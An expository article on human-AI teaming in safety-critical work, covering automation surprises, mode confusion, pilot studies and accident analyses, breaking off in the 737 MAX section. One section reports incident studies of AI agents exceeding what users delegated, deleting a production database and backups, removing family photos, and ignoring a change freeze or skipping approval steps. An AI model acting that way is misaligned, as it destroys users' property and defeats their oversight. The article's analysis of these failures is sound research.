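# Human-AI teaming in safety-critical work: how operators come to understand an AI system, and how that is tested

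## What an operator needs to understand about an AI system

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system share a task and must coordinate on it. In safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure or kill, the person is an operator who supervises, directs or works with the system while it is in use. Operators include pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators, drivers and nurses. They usually have to step in when the system gets something wrong, and to do that in time they need a fair idea of what it will do next. Sometimes the system does something they did not expect, and they notice only once its behaviour looks wrong. Researchers call this an automation surprise, and such surprises have contributed to fatal accidents.

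The difficulty predates AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when once-skilled plant operators have spent a long time monitoring an automatic controller and must take over by hand because something has gone wrong. Their timing is off, so the process overshoots its target, then swings the other way when they correct it. They can no longer tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of their last correction, and each new correction adds to their workload. People who study automation still start from the argument Bainbridge built around this problem.

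### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

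To take over from automation, an operator needs skills that the automation has stopped them from using. Without practice, they lose fine control of timing and knowledge of how the process behaves, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does little to replace that knowledge. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The fault that forces the takeover has probably also put the process into an unusual state, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having lost some through lack of practice.

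Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She thought it was a worse problem that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because it was installed to make decisions faster than a person and take more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has little basis for doing so if human judgement was inadequate for the job in the first place.

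Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in operator training, even though they rarely need the operator. Training cannot cover faults that nobody knows of. Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and industrial practice, and ran no experiment of her own. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events, which is not every supervisor's job. Later experiments supported one part of her argument, that more automation can worsen recovery when the automation fails.

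### An invented adviser for air traffic control

The following example is invented. An air traffic controller is responsible for a block of airspace, called a sector, and must keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An AI adviser receives the radar tracks and flight plans and proposes clearances, which are instructions to a pilot to change heading, level or speed. Each proposal appears on the controller's screen beside the aircraft it concerns. She accepts, changes or rejects it, and nothing reaches the pilot until she acts.

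The adviser uses a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Engineers trained the policy in simulation with a reward function, which scores its behavior. The function deducts many points whenever two aircraft come too close, and a few points for each extra mile flown and each instruction issued. The policy's inputs include a wind forecast and an estimate of each aircraft's weight, neither of which the controller can see. The adviser also has two settings, which programmers wrote as ordinary rules separate from the policy. In conflict mode, the adviser proposes a clearance only when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In flow mode, it also proposes clearances that shorten routes. The supplier issues a new version of the policy several times a year.

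### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from automation research that predates the current wave of AI. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee's survey of the research, written with military command in view, has a useful glossary. **Supervisory control** means that automation runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets the goals, monitors, diagnoses trouble and intervenes. The controller in the example is only partly a supervisor, because she still issues every clearance. She would be fully one if the adviser sent clearances to pilots by itself.

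That difference is one of **level of automation**, the amount of control or authority the system has over a given function. Critics object that scales of these levels treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of work in advance. Defenders reply, as the National Academies report, that a level can change during use and that levels help to predict workload and awareness. Either way, an operator can learn from the level only who may act, which doesn't help her predict what the system will choose.

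A **mode** is a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input. **Mode confusion** is believing that the system is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose the controller thinks the adviser is in conflict mode, but a colleague has left it in flow mode. When a proposal to turn an aircraft appears, she takes it as a warning and starts searching for a second aircraft that does not exist.

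The controller's **mental model** is her working idea of how the AI adviser behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do next. It changes slowly, whereas her **situation awareness** is her picture of the present moment. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. For example, the controller perceives two tracks, understands that they converge at the same level, and projects that they will be 4 miles apart in six minutes. Her picture also has to include the adviser's mode, the data it is working from and what it is likely to propose. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. The studies cover a variety of domains, but their number does not show how strong the link is.

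**Calibrated reliance** is relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It differs from trust, which is an attitude: an operator can trust a system and still check its proposals. A good overall score does not show that reliance is calibrated. If the system is right in 95 of 100 proposals, an operator who accepts all 100 is right 95 times but catches none of the five errors.

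### Team or tool

A National Academies committee defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee judged that such a team outperforms a person or a machine working alone only if the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions using its output, and control it in time. These conditions are expert opinions and have no thresholds, but they are a usable first account of why an operator needs to understand the system.

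The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling an AI system a "teammate" at all. He asks whether designers can deliver what the word promises or whether users will be misled and disappointed. He prefers names such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which make clear that the system serves a person who stays in control. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) interprets him as arguing that calling a system a teammate blurs who is responsible, while calling it a tool steers designers towards predictable results and clear responsibility.

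The National Academies committee conceded that the objection has merit but kept the word. It argued that an AI system can have a role that interlocks with a soldier's, while a helmet or a map cannot, even though the soldier depends on them. Military teams already include dogs, which nobody considers equal to soldiers. The committee said that being a teammate does not imply being like a human or reduce human control. It also admitted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate does.

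Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers and found five main kinds of team. In the largest group, 18 studies or about a third, a single AI system makes a recommendation and a single person decides. Hughes and Habli call this kind "assistant", and it includes the invented adviser. They doubt that findings carry over from one kind of team to another. Even findings from the assistant group may not apply to air traffic control, because 11 of the 18 studies had people classify objects, a very different task from separating aircraft. Some papers, such as *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), keep the word "teammate" but add that it does not imply personhood.

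The word "teammate" matters to anyone assessing an operator's understanding mostly because it affects what the operator expects. People expect a teammate to notice when they are overloaded and to back them up. The adviser does neither, so a controller who learned the word from a sales presentation may have a false mental model of the system before her first shift.

### What a learned component changes

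The designers of a rule-based system write down beforehand what it does in each condition. The rules may be numerous and badly designed, but somebody can list the modes, the events that switch between them and the response in each, and an operator can learn the list. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data. Its engineers chose the data and the reward function but did not write the responses.

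So the adviser's policy has no list of modes to memorise. The controller can memorise conflict mode and flow mode, but these help her predict when proposals will appear and give her little help predicting which ones. She can learn only regularities in the policy, for instance that it tends to propose level changes rather than turns, or that it handles crossing traffic better than one aircraft overtaking another. These regularities have exceptions, which the screen doesn't mark.

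The system's behaviour also varies with inputs she cannot see. It may propose a descent on Monday and a turn on Tuesday in situations that look identical to her, because the wind forecast has changed or one aircraft is heavier and will climb slowly. A consistent policy may therefore look erratic to her. The National Academies say more generally that people and AI systems gather information through very different sensors and sources, and probably interpret it differently, so there is a significant chance of a mismatch.

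An update can change what the system chooses in cases the controller had learned to predict, even if its name and screen stay the same. Programmers who update rule-based software can list the rules they changed, but a supplier that retrains a policy has to compare how the two versions behave to find the differences. Performance can also decline without an update when conditions no longer match the training data, as would happen if airlines introduced aircraft that climb faster. The National Academies call this model drift.

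The computers Bainbridge wrote about followed specified rules, yet operators could not check the computers' decisions in real time. She recommended that where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods, criteria and a pace that the person can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. Ordinary training does nothing to make a learned policy meet that standard.

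The National Academies committee proposed a way to put a number on the gap between expectation and behaviour, which it called the over-promise rate:

over-promise rate = situations in which the system falls short of expectations ÷ all relevant situations

If the adviser disappoints controllers in 14 of 200 situations, the rate is 7%. If 10 of those 14 involve storms, training controllers not to expect useful proposals near storms would lower the rate to 4 in 200, or 2%, with the software unchanged. The committee intended the rate to fall with either better performance or more modest expectations, but it offered the measure as a subject for research. The measure also leaves out good proposals that controllers did not expect, which can still startle them.

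### Two meanings of "demonstration"

Instructors and safety assessors mean different things by demonstrating a system. A teaching demonstration is an example of the system's behaviour that an instructor shows operators so that they learn to predict that behaviour. An acceptance demonstration is observed performance, by a system or by people using it, offered as evidence that a requirement is met.

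Teaching and assessment call for different cases. An instructor picks cases for what they reveal, and may show one aircraft overtaking another ten times in an afternoon although this makes up only one conflict in a hundred. That is sensible for teaching, but such cases can't be used to estimate how often the adviser fails. An assessor needs cases that represent the traffic the adviser will meet, or that deliberately cover its hard conditions, and judges the outcome against a written requirement.

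Showing that an AI system performs well therefore does not show that its operators understand it, or the reverse. If the adviser proposes a safe clearance in all 500 conflicts of a simulated acceptance run, that is evidence about the adviser, but not about whether controllers can predict what it will do, because nobody asked them to. If controllers correctly predict 19 of the next 20 proposals from a different version, including two that would bring aircraft too close together, they understand that version very well, but it should still fail the acceptance test. Having controllers at the desk during the acceptance run helps only to a limited extent, because if the adviser is right every time, nobody sees what they do when it is wrong.

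According to the National Academies, an explanation a computer scientist gets by querying a model afterwards is "in no way equivalent to real-time understanding" by people working under time pressure with lives at stake.

### The order of work

Making operators' understanding good enough, and showing that it is, takes six steps. Each supplies material for the next.

1. Find possible surprises before the system is in use, by looking for situations in which its behaviour and the operator's likely expectation part company.
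2. Design the interface so that it shows what the operator needs in those situations. Whatever the design can make visible, nobody has to memorise.
3. Teach the rest, with demonstrations chosen to make the system's behaviour predictable.
4. Test comprehension on cases that the operators have not seen, including cases where the system is wrong.
5. Run trials. In a validation trial, representative users perform realistic tasks with the complete interface, and assessors judge the results against criteria set beforehand. Separate trials examine how people perform when the system's advice is good and when it is poor.
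6. Re-check after changes. A new version of the adviser's policy can create surprises that the first search had no way of finding, so the search starts again wherever behaviour has changed.

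## How automation surprises arise and how common they are

Finding automation surprises before a system goes into use requires knowing how they arise. Most of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, where automation spread rapidly in the 1980s. Researchers largely agree on the sequence of events in a surprise but disagree about why experienced pilots miss the signs. The answer determines whether the remedy is more vigilance or a system that is easier to understand.

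### From command to surprise

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) summarises the pattern of automation surprises described in earlier cockpit research. The system acts without a command just before. The operator's mental model of the system has a gap, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next. The operator therefore discovers the mismatch late, from behaviour that looks odd, and by then the consequences may already be serious.

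A pilot's account in *CALLBACK*, the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's bulletin of incident reports, shows how ordinary an automation surprise can be. Both pilots confirmed that they had set the autopilot to level off at 3,000 feet, and they started down. Air traffic control also told them to keep 180 knots. Later, the monitoring pilot noticed that the speed had dropped by about 20 knots and was still falling, and pushed the thrust levers forward. At about that time, the crew saw that the autopilot had never captured the altitude and that its mode had changed. They were alerted by the airspeed, although the mode display was in front of them both.

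An automatic system usually acts on instructions given earlier. For example, a pilot programs a route at the gate, and the autopilot turns the aircraft two hours later. The system may also act on a rule that a designer wrote and the pilot has never read. Either way, nothing the pilot has just done prompts them to expect a change.

The cockpit is a poor place for pilots to fill the gaps in their mental models of the automation. Randall Mumaw, then a human factors specialist at Boeing, told a London symposium that pilots were generally skilled in the automation's basic features but weak on why and when to use them. In *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) reported that pilots learned a limited set of procedures without a framework for reasoning about the system, and that they understood especially poorly how it controlled climbs and descents. Training for a new aircraft type covered the basics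 and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. There, the displays showed little of the system's internal state, nobody was available to teach, and the logic was complex enough to look inconsistent.

Pilots learn which modes are active mainly from the flight mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations typically at the top of the main flight display. ACT ARC, a US advisory committee on airline training, says it shows the crew "who is doing what" among the pilots and the automatic systems. When a mode changes, a few letters in the row change, and the pilot has to notice them, know what they stand for, and work out what the aircraft will now do differently.

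That last step is hard because two modes can produce the same behaviour for a long time. In level cruise, an aircraft holding a fixed altitude looks identical to one following a programmed path. A pilot who judges the mode only by the aircraft's behaviour cannot tell which is active until the programmed path descends and the aircraft either follows it or stays level.

### Mode changes nobody commanded

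Modern airliners routinely change mode by themselves. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) illustrate this with a descent into San Francisco in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a review for NASA. The aircraft is cruising at 31,000 feet with its route and descent programmed into the flight management system, the computer that holds the flight plan. Its vertical navigation function, VNAV, has several submodes. VNAV ALT holds an altitude, VNAV PTH follows the programmed path, and VNAV SPD pitches the nose up or down to hold a target speed.

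Air traffic control asks the crew to delay their descent. The aircraft flies level in VNAV ALT past the point where it should have started down, and is soon well above its programmed path. When the controller clears the descent and the crew start down, the mode changes to VNAV SPD. When the aircraft gets close to the programmed path, the system automatically changes the mode a second time, to VNAV PTH.

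The switch matters because it changes the effect of the same action. If a pilot extends the speedbrakes in VNAV SPD, the nose drops to keep the speed up and the aircraft descends more steeply. In VNAV PTH, the aircraft stays on its path and the extra drag slows it down. A pilot who has missed the switch will not get the result they expect from the speedbrakes.

Other changes are side effects of actions the pilot took for another purpose. In a simulator flight that Mumaw describes, a late runway change deleted the take-off speeds from the computer and altered an altitude restriction further along the route. A revised altitude after departure took the aircraft out of VNAV, and the pilot had to re-engage it.

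The invented adviser from the air traffic example could do something similar. Suppose its supplier adds a rule that switches it from flow mode to conflict mode whenever more than 15 aircraft are in the sector. When the sixteenth arrives, the adviser stops proposing shorter routes, though the controller has done nothing to change the mode. Apart from a small label, the only sign of the switch on her screen is that no proposals appear, which is also what she would see if no shorter routes were available.

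To notice a change like that, an operator needs an expectation to compare the display with. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten highly experienced airline pilots about difficult situations and concluded that skilled monitoring consists of checking indications against expected values, and that scanning the instruments in a fixed order is not enough. In one of their cases, which doesn't involve a mode, a pilot enters an air pressure of 30.22 in the altimeter when the correct figure is 29.22, so the aircraft is 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The instrument looks normal, and the crew can catch the error only if they have followed the weather reports and know roughly what the pressure at their destination should be.

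A gap in the mental model also weakens the feedback, because someone who doesn't know what a display should show learns little from it, even when it is correct. Mumaw and colleagues add that, in all their discussions with pilots and airline training departments, they had not yet met a pilot trained in the best way to monitor a modern flight deck.

### What pilots looked at and what they did

The most detailed evidence on this comes from an experiment that Nadine Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published in 2007. Twenty airline pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, each flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All of them flew only that type of aircraft. An experimenter sat in the second pilot's seat, and a controller gave instructions from another room. The researchers recorded where each pilot looked and, after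 the flight, tested how well the pilots understood the automation.

The flight included several events that a well-informed pilot should have noticed and handled. Some were realistic, such as changes of runway and cruising altitude. The experimenters also planned to make the annunciator show a false mode three times, to see whether the pilot would notice.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman) describes one event that left the aircraft in VNAV ALT during cruise, so it would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the correct mode, VNAV PTH, before the descent was due. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT indication but did nothing about it, and the remaining seven apparently never looked at it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and did not understand why it had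 not descended.

Throughout the flight, the pilots watched basic quantities such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected by hand, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sarter and her co-authors attributed this partly to displays that made the automation hard to observe and partly to gaps in what the pilots knew about its more complex modes.

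For anyone responsible for operators' understanding, the most useful result is that nine pilots looked at the mode display and did nothing. Telling them to look more often would not have helped. But eye tracking cannot show what went wrong after they looked. Mumaw and Billman accept that the pilots may not have taken in which submode was displayed, or may have read it correctly without knowing what it would do. They also point out that people's minds wander while their eyes stay on a display.

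The 16 failures in 20 do not show that four in five pilots miss mode problems on an ordinary flight, because an experimenter took the seat of a second pilot who might have helped, and the researchers chose events that were hard to spot. However, an earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that the result was not peculiar to one aircraft or one submode. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett asked 12 active airline pilots to fly approaches in a mode that controls the angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to a mode that controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft sank quickly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft was significantly off the path.

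### Complacency or a wrong frame

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed one explanation of such lapses in 2010. As de Boer and Dekker summarise it, operators who trust a system too much become complacent. They look less often for their own evidence, accept the system's output instead, and so lose situation awareness. As long as nothing contradicts them, they grow more careless. If they then see the system fail, even once, their trust may drop considerably. In the air traffic example, a controller who has accepted 300 good proposals would gradually stop checking the traffic before accepting the next.

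This account assumes there is a best way to divide attention, and that an observer can judge the operator against it. Its remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency, mainly through training.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field offered a different account in 2016. In their account, a pilot fits new information into a working explanation of what is going on, called a frame. The pilot may miss information that does not fit, or find a harmless explanation for it. Surprise comes when the mismatch eventually grows too large for the pilot to keep the frame. The pilot then has to question the old frame and build another, which may take a second or several minutes of confusion. By this account, the controller who mistook a proposed shortcut for a conflict warning had the wrong frame, however closely she was paying attention.

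The idea comes from the research programme of Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, another report for NASA. Woods argued there that researchers should study the people, displays, procedures and automation in a workplace as a single cognitive system. On that view, a surprise is a failure of coordination between the parts, and one person's habits explain little. Rankin and her co-authors recommended that pilots practise with ambiguous and conflicting information to get used to revising a frame. De Boer and Dekker would also consider redesigning the automation so that a correct mental model is easier to form.

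An organisation that chooses the wrong explanation for automation surprises could spend money on the wrong remedy. Reminders to stay vigilant don't help a pilot who is watching closely but misunderstands what they see, and a course on how the modes work does little if the pilot already understands them but has stopped looking.

### How often pilots are surprised

Laboratory studies cannot measure how often surprises happen on ordinary flights, because the experimenters create the surprises. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) instead asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about the surprises they had experienced. They recruited through the pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings, and consider the sample representative of Dutch commercial pilots. The median respondent had 7,500 hours of experience and flew 28 flights a month.

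The pilots reported about three surprises a year each, or roughly one in every 110 flights at 28 flights a month. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one respondent reported damage to an aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimate that once every one to three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

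These are the best available figures for routine flying, but they depend on what volunteers remembered. Pilots with a memorable surprise to report may have been more willing to take part, which would raise the estimate, while surprises that nobody noticed would lower it.

### Does the survey settle the argument?

De Boer and Dekker used four questions from the same survey to test the two explanations against each other. Of the 200 pilots, 180 described a surprise, and 176 said how they had discovered it.

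| Question | What complacency predicts | What a wrong frame predicts | What the pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the system fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably after one event | Not necessarily | Unchanged for 106 of 180 (59%); a marked fall for 17 (9%) |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot who was surprised | The respondent 89%, an alert 7%, the other pilot 5% |
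| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor situation awareness | Too little knowledge of the automation | "System malfunction" in 63% of events; too much trust in 38 events; poor situation awareness in 25 |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the answers fit the frame explanation on all three points. The evidence is weaker than that.

The figure of 89% for pilots who discovered the surprise themselves is largely a result of how the question was worded. The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and someone who remembers exclaiming has nearly always noticed the problem. Pilots could not report surprises they never noticed, such as a wrong mode that happened to do no harm. The ten pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment were off their path before they realised anything was wrong, and in less eventful conditions they might never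 have found out.

The small share of surprises discovered by the other pilot is also weak evidence of whether the cause was complacency or a shared wrong frame. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. When the flying pilot's attention moved from the main flight display to the navigation display, the monitoring pilot's tended to move with it. Two pilots who look in the same place are likely to miss the same things under either explanation.

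Of the pilots, 41% reported some loss of trust, though usually a small one. Parasuraman and Manzey claimed only that one contradictory event *may* reduce trust considerably. A pilot who later realises that the autopilot did what its designers intended has not seen it fail, and has little reason to trust it less. Self-reported trust is also a poor guide to complacency, which shows in how often people check the automation. De Boer and Dekker note that no study had found a strong link between the two. Their statistical tests show that the pilots did not spread their answers evenly over the available options, not that one model is right.

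De Boer and Dekker mix two denominators in reporting what caused the surprises. Pilots could name several causes per event, and gave 315 for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker say that system malfunction played a part in 63% of events, wrong manual input in 24% and lack of knowledge in 19%. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot all be shares of the 315 causes, and the accompanying figure uses events as the base. But the 12% they give for too much trust is 38 of the 315 causes. As a share of events it is 21%, slightly more than lack of knowledge. On the same basis, poor situation awareness rises from 8% to 14%. De Boer and Dekker posted a preprint with the same problem in March 2017 and did not correct it in the version the journal *Safety* published that September.

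Answers to a separate question, about surprises in general, support their case more. On a scale from 1 to 6, pilots rated lack of knowledge at 3.1 as a contributor and too much trust at 2.9. The gap is small, and people may be more willing to admit to not knowing something than to being complacent. Some do admit to complacency. In a report published by the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (2014), a pilot whose aircraft had sunk below its approach path in an unnoticed mode wrote that he or she had relied too heavily on automation and stopped scanning the instruments.

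Most of the support for the frame explanation comes from the 63% who blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker read this as a sign that pilots did not understand the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely break down. But surprises are also rare, at about one in 110 flights, and a breakdown is one of the things most likely to cause one. Without maintenance records, nobody can say how many of these malfunctions were real. One of the few events they describe also doesn't fit the idea that surprise comes from not understanding the system. A pilot programmed a new approach while already on the approach, and the aircraft turned back towards its starting point. The pilot knew why it turned but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

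De Boer and Dekker acknowledge several of these weaknesses, including the reliance on self-report and the possibility that pilots prefer to remember solving the problem themselves. They also derived the predictions for both sides, and Dekker had already taken a position in the debate. He had criticised terms such as complacency in a 2004 article with Erik Hollnagel, and he argued for the frame explanation again in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019).

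Other results give better reasons to suspect gaps in knowledge. In the eye-tracking experiment, nine pilots looked at the wrong mode without acting, and tests after the flight found gaps in pilots' knowledge. The Dutch pilots with less experience had more surprises, whereas complacency built up over years of smooth operation would tend to affect veterans. But seven pilots in the simulator apparently never looked at the mode, and surprises were more common on long duty periods, when attention suffers. Complacency and wrong frames probably both occur, sometimes in the same person. Someone investigating a surprise should find out where the operator was looking and what they believed before choosing a remedy.

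### Wrong, strong and silent

Most surprises in the Dutch survey did no harm, partly because the pilots could still intervene. In 2024, Sidney Dekker and David Woods warned in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* about automation that leaves people much less room to recover, which they call "wrong, strong, and silent".

Dekker and Woods call a system wrong when it acts correctly for the situation represented in its software but the real situation is different. The system cannot detect the difference. It is strong when it has authority to act by itself, and silent when people cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. They add that such systems are often difficult to direct, so even an operator who realises what is happening struggles to stop them. Their main example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic system with a faulty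 sensor input repeatedly pushed the nose down and 346 people died.

They also object to how engineers draw the boundary of a system. If "the automation" means only the software, then software that follows its specification has not failed, even when a broken sensor gives it false data. This complicates the survey result about malfunctions, because a pilot who ticks "system malfunction" after a bad sensor reading is correctly reporting a fault in the aircraft, even if the software worked as specified.

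Dekker and Woods want developers to treat this kind of misbehaviour as a top-level failure in their risk analyses and tests, instead of handling it case by case. They argue from accidents and earlier research, and do not estimate how often such failures occur. Their argument is compatible with the Dutch figures, because the roughly 600 surprises that two hundred pilots have between them each year are enough to show that the typical surprise is mild, but far too few to measure a catastrophe that happens once in millions of flights. An assessor who learns that operators are often surprised and rarely harmed should therefore ask what the system has the authority to do when its inputs are wrong.

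A bad weight estimate could make the hypothetical air traffic adviser propose a climb that the aircraft cannot manage. As long as the controller issues every clearance herself, she has a chance to reject it. If the supplier lets the adviser send clearances directly, the same policy with the same error can send that clearance without her approval, while the adviser gives her no more or less feedback than before.

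### The same pattern in AI agents

Software agents built on AI models now have that kind of authority in offices and homes, where they write and run code, move files and spend money. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 kinds of failure between the person and the agent. An incident could involve more than one kind. They also separated incidents where the person took part in each of the agent's contributions, which they call low autonomy, from those where the agent took the lead and worked alone between check-ins.

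Several of Wang and colleagues' categories match the steps of an automation surprise, and they make the connection to that concept and to mode error themselves. In 261 incidents, the agent did more than the user thought they had delegated. A journalist asked one agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen with his card. In 38 incidents, the user could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. One user asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

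Noticing the error did not always help. In 81 incidents users could not easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent, and in 60 they could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. This is another example of the "difficult to direct" problem, and the agent acted too quickly for operator training to have helped.

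Of those 60 incidents, 54 involved agents working with high autonomy, although such agents account for only 242 of the 695 incidents overall. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of their categories, because the databases contain what journalists and others chose to publicise, and nobody knows how often agents are used without incident. The incidents show that these failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, or to establish that autonomy removes the chance to intervene. When Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, they also found 23 that belonged in the collection.

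Most of the people involved were members of the public who, unlike pilots or controllers, had never trained on the system, and they more often lost data or money than aircraft. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. The finding that applies best to safety-critical work is about the source of these failures. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation sets up the agent, and only partly on the AI model inside it. They warn that approval steps can also fail, because an agent may skip one or inherit the permissions of the employee who was supposed to be checked, and people who approve the same kind of request all day may stop reading it. Written prohibitions are no more reliable when the agent receives them as just another instruction in its prompt. In one case, an agent deleted a company founder's database after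 he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

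## Three accidents traced from expectation to outcome

An investigator who wants to know why operators were surprised has to establish what they expected, and no recorder stores that. A timeline with four entries keeps the recorded facts apart from the inferences:

1. What the system did, from its recorders.
2. What it displayed, from the recorders and the design documents.
3. What the operators expected, from their words and actions, their training and the manuals they had.
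4. When they could have noticed the mismatch.

Any account of what the operators expected is always partly inference, so it is best based on material from before the accident. The last entry needs both the time when a sign of trouble first appeared and the time when one appeared that someone with the operators' knowledge could have interpreted.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a faulty radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal.

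The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The left one gave a height of −8 feet in mid-air, and the system treated the reading as valid. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot, which used the right-hand altimeter and had the correct height. But the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, took its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on. As the crew started their final descent, the autothrottle went into a mode intended for the last 27 feet of a landing and closed the throttles. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its approach path, and the speed fell.

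| Entry | Turkish Airlines 1951 |
|---|---|
| What the system did | By 10:24:23, the autothrottle had entered its landing mode near 2,000 feet and cut thrust to idle |
| What it displayed | The word RETARD on both pilots' displays; later a falling airspeed, a flashing frame around it and a high nose; at 10:25:47 the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall |
| What the crew expected | Idle thrust while they lost height and speed, then enough thrust to hold the speed they had selected (inferred) |
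| When they could have noticed | First sign by 10:24:23, when RETARD appeared; first clear contradiction at 10:25:23, when speed fell below the selected 144 knots |

The crew had good reason to expect idle thrust. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up with the runway from 5.5 nautical miles out, although the controllers' procedures called for at least 6.2 at that altitude. The aircraft was therefore above the glide path, the sloping line it should follow to the runway, and had to descend and slow down at the same time. It was still flying too fast after it reached the glide path, and the crew then selected a lower speed for landing. For most of the minute after RETARD appeared, closed throttles were consistent with what the crew were trying to do.

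The stall warning came 24 seconds after the speed fell below 144 knots. The captain, who was also instructing the first officer, spent those seconds on a landing checklist that the crew should already have finished. A third pilot was on board to catch anything the other two missed, but the captain had just asked him to warn the cabin crew about the landing.

Four other 737 flights that came to the Board's attention support the idea that descending to the glide path from above hid the fault. Their autothrottles also switched to landing mode too early, but the aircraft were already steady on the glide path, where the engines would not normally be at idle, and the crews landed safely. Four flights is a small sample, and some of the crews may have been forewarned, because Boeing notified every 737 operator a week after the accident.

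The Turkish crew knew about the altimeter failure. The captain had said "radio altimeter" after a false landing gear warning, and the third pilot mentioned the failure about 13 seconds after the throttles closed. But they had no way of knowing how it affected the thrust. The Dutch Safety Board found that none of the 737's pilot manuals or training documents described the link between the left altimeter and the autothrottle. The Board called the event an automation surprise and attributed it to an incomplete or even incorrect mental model.

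The Board also criticised the crew's flying. In poor visibility, Turkish Airlines required pilots to abandon an approach that was not stable by 1,000 feet, but the crew continued. When the stick shaker (the stall warning) started, the first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. Nobody applied full thrust until nine seconds after the warning, and by then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet.

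### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The pilots of the 737 MAX did not know about an entire function of the aircraft, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had fitted larger engines than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. MCAS countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on how Boeing had assessed the system's safety, explains that MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the measured angle of attack was still high.

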